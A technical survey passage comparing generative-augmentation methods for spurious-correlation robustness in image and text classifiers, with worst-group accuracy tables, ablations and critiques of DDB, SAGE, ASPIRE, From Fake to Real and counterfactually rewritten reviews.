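A prompt such as "landbird" may not produce birds like those in the dataset, so the method first uses textual inversion. This adds a new word to the generator's vocabulary and adjusts only the vector for that word, until prompts containing it reproduce a few dozen example pictures. Examples from the rare groups are preferable because a segmentation model sometimes includes part of the background in its outline of the animal. The generator then repaints that part too, and is more likely to fill it with water if the word was learned from landbirds on water.

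Next they choose the pictures to edit by taking those with the lowest loss in each class, because an ordinary network usually has a low loss on pictures that fit the spurious correlation. Of the 1,300 landbird pictures they chose, 1,292 had land backgrounds. The selection made no difference for waterbirds, because they chose nearly all of them.

Many edits fail, so the method keeps a picture only if it passes two checks using the ordinary network. The network's probability for the old label must fall below the average for that class in the training data. The repainted region must also contribute enough to the score for the new label. On Waterbirds, these checks removed 924 of 2,412 edited pictures. On MetaShift, they removed 299 of the 400 dogs edited into cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing in the original picture.

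A network that relies heavily on water will still classify a perfectly rendered image of a sparrow on a lake as a waterbird, so the first check will discard that image. The most useful counterfactual examples may therefore be the most likely to be discarded.

Finally, Yazdan Parast and colleagues retrain the ordinary network on the real and generated pictures together, giving the generated ones extra weight. An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (2025), lists these weights. For Waterbirds, the total loss is the average loss over the whole batch, plus 6 times the average loss on one set of generated pictures and 10 times the average loss on the other, so real pictures receive at most a seventeenth of the total weight.

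### Finding the rare groups without labels

Both of these methods use group labels at some stage. *SAGE* replaces them with clusters of similar images. It converts each image into a vector with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and clusters the vectors separately within each class, in the hope that waterbirds on land will form their own clusters.

The method gives each cluster a new word, as in textual inversion, but also trains the generator further on the dataset. It then merges clusters whose words have nearly the same meaning and generates as many images as the training set contains. It samples each merged cluster in inverse proportion to its size, so a cluster of 25 pictures supplies ten times as many images as one of 250.

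A small cluster may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting. To check the clusters against the true backgrounds, SAGE reports purity, the share of pictures that have the most common attribute value in their cluster. Purity is 93.7% on Waterbirds, but putting each class into a single cluster would already give 86.0%, because most birds are on their usual background. On CelebA, purity is 98.2%, compared with 58.0% for one cluster per class, so the clusters separate men from women very well.

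SAGE uses the generator again to make a small set with equal numbers of images from every merged cluster. After ordinary training on the real and generated images, it applies DFR, refitting the last layer on this small balanced set instead of on real balanced data.

In *ASPIRE*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) look for the spurious attribute in the training pictures. They caption the pictures, have a language model list the objects and the background in each caption, and remove or replace these in the picture one at a time. If an ordinary network then misclassifies the edited picture, the missing item may be a spurious cue. They train a generator on the edited pictures to make new ones without the cue. Prompts alone were not enough, because Stable Diffusion, an image generator, usually drew dogs even when asked for "a dog sled without a dog".

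### Worst-group accuracy

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The ranges for ordinary training combine results from three papers. Every other figure is a mean, with its spread where reported. DaC (Decompose-and-Compose) is an earlier method that combines parts of real images and uses no generator.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
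| Ordinary training | None | 70.8 to 74.6 | 42.2 to 44.6 | 61.3 to 67.0 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 67.1 ± 3.5 |
| DFR | Validation, also to fit the last layer | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 72.8 ± 0.6 |
| DaC | Validation | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 81.9 ± 0.7 | 78.3 ± 1.6 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Training and validation | 92.5 ± 0.3 | Not tested | 81.7 ± 2.2 |
| DDB, its own figures | Validation | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 85.8 ± 1.4 | 81.2 ± 0.2 |
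| DDB, according to Yadav and colleagues | Validation | 88.4 ± 1.8 | Not tested | 78.2 ± 2.2 |
| *SAGE* | None | 89.5 ± 0.1 | 85.7 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 1.8 |
| ASPIRE with ordinary training | None | 78.7 ± 1.3 | 50.5 ± 0.8 | Not tested |
| ASPIRE with GroupDRO | Training and validation | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.1 | Not tested |

On Waterbirds, the best methods with synthetic images do no better than DFR, which uses none. They also have little room to improve. Kirichenko and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which background and label were unrelated in the training set, and ordinary training on it reached 91.9%. Generated images are unlikely to beat a dataset balanced from the start.

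The reported spreads understate the uncertainty in these figures because they measure only how much the score varies between training runs, not how much it would vary with other test images. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about one point, which is too large to rank methods that score between 91% and 93%. The standard error is about 2.5 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA and nearly 3 points for the 201 cats in MetaShift.

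DDB's spread of ± 0.1 covers only repeated retraining on one set of generated pictures, and generating a new set may change the result more. Yazdan Parast and colleagues tried textual inversion with 10, 20, 30 and 40 example pictures and got 90.5%, 89.9%, 93% and 90.3%. Their headline figure is the best of these, 93%. The results show no steady trend, which suggests that chance accounts for two or three percentage points. The 88.4% that Yadav and colleagues report is therefore less surprising than the small spread implies.

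Access to group labels matters more than these small differences. DFR fits its last layer on 532 Waterbirds validation images, 133 from each group. Yadav and colleagues also need a group label for every training image, and still don't beat DFR. SAGE scores about three points less than DFR but uses no group labels, so it is fairer to compare it with other methods that use none. The best earlier ones in the SAGE paper's comparison reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, 78.0% on CelebA and 73.5% on MetaShift. SAGE's lead over them is negligible on Waterbirds but 7.7 points on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. Synthetic images seem most useful when nobody has recorded the spurious attribute.

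Diffusion methods also help more when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, as in MetaShift, where all three beat both GroupDRO and DFR. Yadav and colleagues' method beats DFR by 8.9 points, about two standard errors. But DaC reaches 78.3% by recombining real pictures, so most of this advantage may come from the new combinations rather than from diffusion models.

Ghosh and colleagues saw their largest gain in a similar case. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes, several spurious cues per class and no training images without them. Adding generated images to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 12.6% to 50.1%. But GroupDRO scored 65.6% without generated images, and adding them raised this by only 1.8 points.

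### Separating the images from the training objective

Each of these methods changes both the data and how the network learns from them. Ablations, which remove one component at a time, give some idea of what each component contributes, and SAGE has the clearest set.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on real images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
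| With untargeted generated images added | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| With images for small clusters added | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Real images, last layer refitted on balanced generated set | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Real images, last layer refitted on balanced real set | 89.7 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| Complete method | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

The untargeted images, generated from a prompt that named only the class, did not help on Waterbirds or CelebA and helped only slightly on MetaShift. Ghosh and colleagues tested another generator that imitates each class as a whole. Its images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.4% to 71.8% with ordinary training, and also lowered it with all eight other training methods. Average accuracy rose slightly with ordinary training, so the average alone would have hidden the harm. These results are expected, because images that copy the original proportions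 do not balance the groups.

Images aimed at rare groups help, but not much on their own. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, they raised accuracy by 4.3 points in both SAGE and ASPIRE. The exact match is partly luck, because SAGE used a single random seed for this comparison and its ordinary networks varied by about as much from run to run. In both papers, accuracy remained far below the 88% or more that reweighting the real images achieves.

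Most of SAGE's improvement comes from refitting the last layer, which accounts for 15.4 of the 16.3 points gained on Waterbirds and 38.0 of the 41.1 gained on CelebA. The added training images matter more on MetaShift, where refitting accounts for 9.2 of the 14.9 points. Using a few hundred balanced synthetic images to refit the last layer therefore improves results more than adding thousands to the training set.

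The figures for the generated sets are the best results from three set sizes. On MetaShift, the three sizes gave 62.6%, 68.5% and 73.4%, and the smallest did worse than ordinary training. Someone without group labels would have no direct way to tell which size was best.

The CelebA column also understates the value of real validation data. SAGE fitted the last layer only once, on one random balanced selection. Kirichenko and colleagues average ten such fits and penalise the use of many features. They reach 88.3% with real images, more than the complete SAGE method does.

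In Yadav and colleagues' ablation on Waterbirds, omitting the step that pairs variants lowers worst-group accuracy from 92.5% to 89.6%. Without that step, the method is GroupDRO trained on the generated variants. Plain GroupDRO on real images scores 91.6% in the same paper, so there is no sign that the variants help without the pairing. Much of the final score also depends on careful tuning. Using a single learning rate for all layers lowers it to 85.8%, and omitting the two passes with equal group weights lowers it to 87.7%.

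An inconsistency in the paper makes the 89.6% harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues say each variant belongs to the group of its new background. Half of the new backgrounds are land, so there should be about 2,200 waterbirds on land after generation. Their table lists 280, five times the original 56. If GroupDRO used the groups in the table, half of the variants had the wrong background label, which could explain why adding them did not help.

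They also did not try the pairing step with simpler images, made by pasting each bird onto several real scenes. This would have shown whether the benefit requires a diffusion model or only a change of background.

The quality of the edits clearly matters for DDB. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.3% without the checks that discard bad pictures and 88.9% without textual inversion. Even the lower figure is well above the 77.5% and 78.7% that SAGE and ASPIRE achieve by adding images to ordinary training. Two likely reasons are that DDB raises the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 825 and that it weights them heavily. Yazdan Parast and colleagues did not test the same pictures with equal weights, so the two effects cannot be separated.

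Worst-group accuracy can also rise without any new backgrounds. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the pixels of each training picture to push an ordinary network's prediction towards a randomly chosen label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and the randomly chosen labels. The new network classified normal test pictures well, even though the visible bird and background no longer predicted the label in its training data. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. When a network trained on new backgrounds gains ten points over ordinary training, the gain is therefore weak evidence that it learned from those backgrounds.

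### Prompts that name the test backgrounds

Yadav and colleagues used four prompts for Waterbirds, describing an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. Three of these kinds of scene also appear in the test set. DDB keeps the original backgrounds, which come from the same four categories as the test set's, and SAGE learns its clusters from the training pictures. A high score on Waterbirds therefore shows that a network can recognise familiar kinds of birds against backgrounds they rarely appeared with in the real training data, but it doesn't show how the network would classify them against a new kind of background, such as a desert.

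The CelebA test also contains no new value of gender or hair colour. A high score on such a test is a real achievement if the model's users know which attribute is spurious and expect to meet only its known values, but it is much less informative otherwise.

MetaShift goes further by testing networks on pictures with a shelf, which is not one of the four training objects. The prompts of Yadav and colleagues name those four objects, a bed, a sofa, a bench and a bicycle, but not a shelf. SAGE offers the cleanest evidence here because it also does not use the validation pictures. Its networks improved from 64.2% to 79.1% on shelves, which neither the real nor the generated training data were meant to contain. But shelves may be an easy case, because a picture of a shelf may contain fewer misleading cues for a network that has learned to associate sofas with cats and bicycles with dogs.

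Yadav and colleagues also tested their method on pictures of foxes and wolves from NICO++, a collection of animals in different surroundings. The training pictures showed grass, rock, water and outdoor scenes such as roads, while the test pictures showed autumn scenes and dim light. The researchers deliberately left both test conditions out of the prompts. Worst-group accuracy was 87.4% ± 3.8 with the synthetic images, 74.9% ± 1.8 with ordinary training and 87.3% ± 3.9 with DFR. DFR had an advantage in this comparison because it normally fits its last layer on validation pictures, which here showed autumn and dim light. However, both animals appeared in all four training surroundings, and the link between animal and surroundings was weak. For example, foxes made up 63% of the pictures on grass. The gain is therefore better evidence that synthetic images help with new surroundings than that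 they remove a strong spurious correlation.

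## Experiments on synthetic data as a new source of spurious cues

In both SAGE and ASPIRE, adding generated images of rare groups to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only slightly. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) offers an explanation for such weak results. When the large groups consist of photographs and the small ones mostly of generated images, a network that can tell the two kinds of image apart can still predict the label without using the bird's features.

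### Background and provenance together

In the balanced bird set, 900 of the 950 images in each small group are synthetic. Background alone no longer predicts the label. Whether an image is real or synthetic doesn't predict it alone either, because half of the images of each kind show waterbirds. But a rule that combines the two, labelling real images with water and synthetic images with land as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, is right for 3,700 of the 3,800 images, or 97.4%. Its only errors are the 100 real images that the old background rule also got wrong.

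When deployed, the classifier will see only photographs, so the rule reduces to "water means waterbird". The classifier would misclassify every waterbird on land, as before.

Spreading the generated images evenly over the groups prevents this, because neither cue then predicts the label among the synthetic images. But a network could still classify photographs by their background and generated images by the bird, and would also be right on 97.4% of the training set. Either way, the same 100 photographs are the only real images that contradict the background rule, and their share of the training set has fallen from 5% to 2.6%.

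A network may not learn such rules. Combining the background with whether an image is a photograph or generated is harder than using a single cue. Judging photographs and generated images by different features requires two procedures, whereas recognising the bird would work for every image.

### What the theorem covers

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images can never remove the problem completely. Let Y be the label, B the background and G the provenance. Suppose that water is more common than land among the real waterbirds, and land more common than water among the real landbirds. Then, whatever synthetic images someone adds,

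P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

Their proof is by contradiction. If the label were independent of background and provenance together, real pictures with water would make up the same share of waterbird images as of landbird images, and the same would hold for real pictures with land. Let W and L be the total numbers of waterbird and landbird images, real and synthetic. In the bird example, independence requires 950/W = 50/L and 50/W = 950/L. The first equation gives W = 19L and the second gives L = 19W, so adding synthetic images can never satisfy both.

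A shorter argument is that synthetic images don't change the proportion of waterbirds among the photographs, which is 95% for those with water and 5% for those with land. The argument applies whenever label and background are linked in the photographs, so it covers cases that the theorem leaves out, such as CelebA, where women outnumber men among both the blond and the non-blond training images.

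The theorem doesn't establish how strong the remaining link is or whether a network will use it. It also applies only when images are added and the real ones are left as they are. Someone could discard photographs until each group had 50 real ones, or count each photograph in the small groups 19 times, and then add equal numbers of generated images to every group. Label, background and provenance would then satisfy the independence condition.

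Replacing every photograph with edited versions also avoids the theorem, since every training image is then synthetic. Editing each bird onto the opposite background and keeping the originals is not enough, because the rule that combines background and provenance is right for 3,800 of the resulting 4,000 pictures, or 95%. Feder and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof only by assuming exact edits, which leave no trace. With imperfect edits, the program should also repaint the original kind of background, so that pictures with water and pictures with land carry the same traces.

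*From Fake to Real* first trains a network on a balanced set of synthetic images, then fine-tunes it on real photographs. Each stage uses only one kind of image, so whether an image is synthetic or real cannot help the network predict its label.

### Mixing the images or separating them

Qraitem and colleagues compared this two-stage training with two ways of mixing real and generated images. Uniform balancing adds generated images to the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, and additive balancing adds the same number to every group. All three methods used the same number of images, generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts that named both the label and the spurious attribute.

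The study covers over 5,000 experiments on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, networks had to tell whether a person was smiling, and gender was the spurious attribute. In UTKFace, also a face dataset, gender was the label and age the spurious attribute. SpuCo Animals has four classes (small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds), and the spurious attribute was the surroundings (indoors, outdoors, land or water). Removing images from the small groups varied the strength of the correlation, so that 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of each class had its usual attribute. The lowest level for SpuCo Animals was 95%.

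The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The SpuCo Animals and UTKFace figures are averages over all correlation strengths. The CelebA-HQ figures come from a vision transformer, while those in the other columns come from a ResNet-50.

| Method | SpuCo Animals | UTKFace | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no synthetic images | 30.6 ± 5.4 | Not listed | 54.2 ± 4.0 |
| Uniform balancing | 59.5 ± 8.2 | 36.5 ± 12.8 | 64.9 ± 2.6 |
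| Additive balancing | 48.9 ± 5.8 | 40.2 ± 10.3 | 60.1 ± 1.7 |
| Two-stage training | 72.6 ± 2.3 | 56.2 ± 3.7 | 82.8 ± 1.5 |

Two-stage training clearly performs best, but mixing synthetic images with photographs still beats using no synthetic images on both datasets where the table allows the comparison. On SpuCo Animals, both stages and their order matter. Pretraining alone gave 51.2%, and training on the photographs before the synthetic images gave 59.6%.

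The results for additive balancing are consistent with the network treating photographs and generated images differently. On SpuCo Animals, worst-group accuracy with additive balancing was 80.7% on synthetic test images but only 48.9% on photographs. Synthetic images may simply be easier to classify, but the gap between average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy was also much larger on photographs (28 points, against 10 on synthetic images). After two-stage training, the gap was 11 points on photographs and 7 on synthetic images.

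Pretraining on synthetic images with the same skewed proportions as the real photographs gave nearly half the gain of pretraining on balanced ones. With ordinary training on CelebA-HQ, a ResNet-50 scored 58.9%. Skewed synthetic pretraining raised this to 69.6%, and balanced pretraining raised it to 82.3%.

Qraitem and colleagues also combined mixing with GroupDRO, resampling and DFR, and treated each pair of background and provenance as a separate value of the spurious attribute. Averaged over all datasets and strengths of correlation, this raised additive balancing from 52.6% to 69.0%. Two-stage training with ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.3%. A user who knows the group of every photograph can therefore get almost the same result by mixing, but two-stage training does not need those labels in training.

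Some mixed training sets also work well. DDB, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues that repaints the animal, adds generated pictures to the same training set as the photographs. Nearly all the generated pictures with land show waterbirds, so the background, together with whether a picture is generated, predicts the label. DDB still did far better on the worst group of Waterbirds than ordinary training did.

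*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic images to between 500 and 58,499 real ones, and found that the effect of this additive balancing depended on the amount of real data. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images and about 20,000 real ones matched the average subgroup performance of classifiers trained on all 58,499 real images alone. With only 500 real images, adding the synthetic ones made performance worse.

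### How fine-tuning brings the bias back

The photographs used for fine-tuning still have their original bias. A network pretrained on generated birds will make mistakes on photographs because they look different from the generated images, and relying on the background corrects most of those mistakes. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn the bias in this way. Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with GroupDRO or resampling raised its average score by about three points, which suggests that the network did relearn some of the bias during ordinary fine-tuning.

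How much the network relearns probably depends on how far fine-tuning changes it. Qraitem and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, based on validation results. They say they tried rates down to 10⁻⁷, but the fine-tuning rates they list as chosen include 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. At such low rates, 20 passes through the data barely change the weights. Two-stage training may therefore succeed partly because fine-tuning changes the network so little.

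Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, limit the change more directly by pretraining on balanced synthetic images, then freezing everything except the last layer and fitting that layer to the photographs. They used the same settings for every dataset and also tested From Fake to Real with its published code. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in per cent for each dataset's usual correlation and for one of 99.9%.

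| Method | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, usual | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace, usual | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| From Fake to Real | 69.5 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| Last layer only, standard generator | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
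| Last layer only, Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

The clearest sign that the bias returned is on CelebA at 99.9%, where From Fake to Real, which fine-tunes the whole network, did worse than ordinary training, while fitting only the last layer gave 77.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning the whole network, because Basu and colleagues also discarded the quarter of generated images that matched their prompts or groups least well, and added a loss that pulls images of the same class together. But their GroupDRO results also suggest that fine-tuning brings the bias back. When they used GroupDRO to fine-tune a network pretrained on Clustered DreamBooth images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 99.9% was 64.4%, compared with 81.8% when they fitted only the last layer.

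The table also shows when synthetic images are worth using. GroupDRO was the best method on all three datasets at the usual correlation, but it collapsed at 99.9% because the small groups were almost empty. On UTKFace at its usual correlation, ordinary training beat From Fake to Real and the last-layer method with the standard generator. Mixing real and synthetic images in a single stage also did worse than using them in two stages, which Basu and colleagues attribute to the difference between the two kinds of images.

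### How easily networks detect generated images

Provenance can act as a shortcut only if a network can detect it. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, tested this with four recent generators: FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. They used another model to describe photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, then gave the generators those descriptions as prompts, so the real and generated sets had nearly the same content. A classifier separated the two sets almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look photorealistic.

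They then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated test images and up to 99.25% of the real ones. This shows that a network can learn to base its answer on whether an image is real or generated as well as on its content, as the shortcut requires. Odunlami and colleagues stress that such a network would almost certainly never arise in normal training. When they trained 90 architectures on generated images alone, the networks with lower error on generated test images usually had lower error on real ones too.

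Real and generated images can differ in something as simple as contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, split real chest X-rays at random into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They then gave the network, which had never seen a generated X-ray, pairs of one real and one generated X-ray. The same type scored higher in about 95% of pairs. For a similar detector of sharpness, the figure was about 63%.

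Editing also leaves traces. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that detectors can recognise inpainted pictures by traces that the decoder leaves even outside the mask. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask removes the traces there but not in the repainted area. Other cues come from the content of the edits, such as findings in edited chest X-rays that the prompt didn't ask for, or the habits of crowdworkers who rewrite texts.

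Newer generators don't necessarily reduce the problem. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares classifiers trained on images from 13 generators. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 79.6% accuracy on new images from the same generator and 45.5% on photographs. With the much newer Qwen, the figures were 97.9% and 9.9%. The three generators that gave the highest accuracy on synthetic images gave the three lowest on photographs. Images from these generators seem to contain features that make the classes easy to separate but are missing or misleading in photographs. Such features are spurious cues even when the training data contains no real images, and separate training stages would not remove them.

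### Correlations from the generator's training data

A generator can also introduce the correlation that its images are meant to break. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often generated water when they asked for a waterbird on land. If this happened in 30% of the 900 images meant for that group, waterbirds would make up 56% of all images with water, even though the image counts by prompt would still look balanced.

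More specific prompts, such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement", can help, but they require knowledge of the species and their usual surroundings. Basu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the generator on the real images of each group. Their best version, Clustered DreamBooth, divides each group into clusters of similar images and fine-tunes a separate generator on each cluster. At the usual correlation, it beat the standard generator on all three datasets. At a correlation of 99.9%, the small groups had too few images for this, so the researchers adapted generators trained on the large groups, such as using a generator trained on blond women to make images of blond men. On UTKFace, many of the resulting images were irrelevant or unlike the dataset, and the method did worse than the standard generator.

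When a prompt leaves out the spurious attribute, the generator determines it. In Qraitem and colleagues' experiments on CelebA-HQ, pretraining with prompts that named only the expression gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 82.3% when the prompts also named the gender. They suspect that Stable Diffusion's own gender imbalance caused the difference.

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, cite earlier work in which diffusion models produced more white-skinned than dark-skinned faces even when their training data were balanced. Their method corrects such imbalances during generation. A small classifier uses the generator's internal features to estimate, for example, the share of women in a batch of unfinished faces, and the method then shifts the whole batch towards the desired share. This mostly changes faces that could still become either male or female, and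 distorts fewer images than assigning a gender to each face in advance. But it balances only the attributes that the user names, so a generator that gives all women the same lighting would still do so.

### Using known provenance to guide the network

A program that edits an image can record which pixels it changed. Nagano and colleagues use this record to penalise a network for relying on the edited parts. If f_y(x) is the network's score for the correct label y, its gradient with respect to the image x shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

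L = L_cls + α · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖²

The mask M is 1 for pixels that still belong to the original object and 0 for edited pixels, ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a gull with a repainted background, only the gradients in the background add to the loss, so training makes the score less sensitive to the background pixels.

In CutMix, the source image of each pixel is known exactly, and the penalty discourages each label's score from depending on the other image's pixels. When a diffusion model edits an image, Nagano and colleagues estimate the mask by marking the pixels that changed most.

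They tested the penalty on images edited by ALIA, an earlier method that uses text prompts to change backgrounds and other surroundings. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent. CUB contains images of 200 bird species, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from around the world.

| Training | CUB | iWildCam | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 70.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| With edited images | 71.7 | 83.5 | 71.4 |
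| With edited images and the penalty | 72.0 ± 0.1 | 84.4 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 1.6 |

The penalty helps most on Waterbirds, the dataset with a strong spurious correlation. These figures aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables, because they are not worst-group accuracies and because the starting point of 62.2% is far below the average accuracy of about 90% that ordinary networks reach on Waterbirds in other papers.

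It is also unclear how much the mask contributes to this gain. When Nagano and colleagues enlarged or shrank the marked object by 30%, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by less than one point. They present this as robustness, but admit that many of the estimated masks include leftover background or artefacts. On a separate task of locating birds in pictures, the proper mask gave 65.1%, against 60.5% for a random mask and 61.1% for a penalty on the whole image. They did not report that comparison for Waterbirds, where a penalty on all gradients might have produced part of the improvement.

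The method has other limits. It does not penalise traces that the decoder leaves on the bird itself, since the mask counts those pixels as original. A small gradient means that slight changes to the background hardly affect the score, but larger changes, such as replacing a lake with a forest, may still affect it. The mask would have to be reversed for edits like DDB's, which repaint the animal and keep the background. An image generated entirely from a prompt has no original pixels to mark.

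### Which remedies have met in the same test

The most direct comparisons come from Qraitem and colleagues, who tested two-stage training against both forms of mixing, and Basu and colleagues, who tested it against their last-layer version and GroupDRO. In both papers, separating real and synthetic images worked better than mixing them. Under extreme correlations, Qraitem and colleagues found that full fine-tuning remained stable on CelebA-HQ, while Basu and colleagues, using a different label and without the same tuning, found that it failed on CelebA.

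*SAGE* compares its results with those of DDB, ASPIRE and Clustered DreamBooth, but not From Fake to Real. It scores slightly above Clustered DreamBooth on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though its main training stage mixes real and generated images. Refitting the last layer on generated images alone may have helped, because whether an image is real or generated cannot predict the label in that step.

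Nagano and colleagues compare their penalty with training on the same edited images without the penalty, but not with two-stage training. None of these four papers tests passing every photograph through the same editor and training only on its outputs.

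## Text experiments with rewritten examples

Most of the image methods keep the bird and change its background. In the best-known text experiments, people instead rewrite the part of a text that determines its label, change the label to match, and leave the rest alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) recruited online workers to do this for two tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In natural language inference, it classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

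### Reversing the verdict of a review

The workers received 2,500 film reviews, half of them positive. They had to edit each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst ever" scene in a sports film to the "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it.

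In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. A worker who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one has no reason to remove the word "horror", so it appears once with each label. The same happens to cues that few people would think to list, such as "script" and "minutes", which also predicted negative reviews.

A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews but only 51.0% on edited ones, about the same as guessing. When trained on edited reviews, it scored 58.3% on originals and 91.2% on edited reviews. Training on both sets raised its score on originals to 83.7%, with 87.3% on edited reviews. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, depended less on spurious cues. It scored 82.2% on edited reviews after training on originals alone, and 95.1%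 after training on both sets.

A model could score well on edited reviews because it has learned how these workers edit, so reviews from other sources are a better test. The table compares the percentage accuracy of models trained on 3,400 original reviews with that of models trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edited.

| Test data | Linear classifier, originals | Linear classifier, half edited | BERT, originals | BERT, half edited |
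|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Across five types of model and three test sets, the edited data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Differences between the edited and original reviews could have undermined this result. BERT can distinguish the two 77.3% of the time, and "horror" goes with negative labels in the originals but positive ones in the edits. A network that detected the edits could therefore still use genre to predict the label, much as a network trained on both photographs and generated images can combine the background with whether the image is generated. Kaushik and colleagues raised this concern themselves, but the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that the models learned something more useful.

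In a later paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) asked why a model would use genre when the verdict is in the text. In their linear model, a hidden cause affects both a core feature and a spurious one, but only the core feature affects the outcome. If every coefficient and variance is 1, least-squares regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0. If the core feature is measured with noise of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because the spurious feature helps to estimate the true value of the core one. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like this noise. Setting the core feature independently of the hidden cause, as editing roughly does, returns the spurious weight to 0 even when the noise remains.

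In one experiment, researchers replaced words at random in the film reviews used to train a linear classifier. Replacing words in the passages that people had identified as deciding the label lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing words outside those passages lowered accuracy on film reviews by about 10 points but raised it on Yelp reviews by 1.5. The words outside those passages therefore helped mainly on reviews like those in the training set.

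### No gain on inference

For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of about 1,700 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset, so that each pair also had a version with each of the other two labels. With the originals, this gave 8,300 pairs. The edits addressed a known flaw in SNLI. A model given only the hypotheses can get 69% of the labels right, because their writers used telltale words, such as "not" in contradictions. Editing the premise makes the same hypothesis appear with all three labels. After these edits, a model trained only on hypotheses scored 44.0% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for training on the same number of ordinary hypotheses.

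Removing that cue did not make models better on other inference data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, and trained another RoBERTa model on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested both on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with texts from ten other sources. The model trained on the original and edited pairs did no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. It did beat a model trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the edits helped somewhat as extra data, but new pairs helped at least as much.

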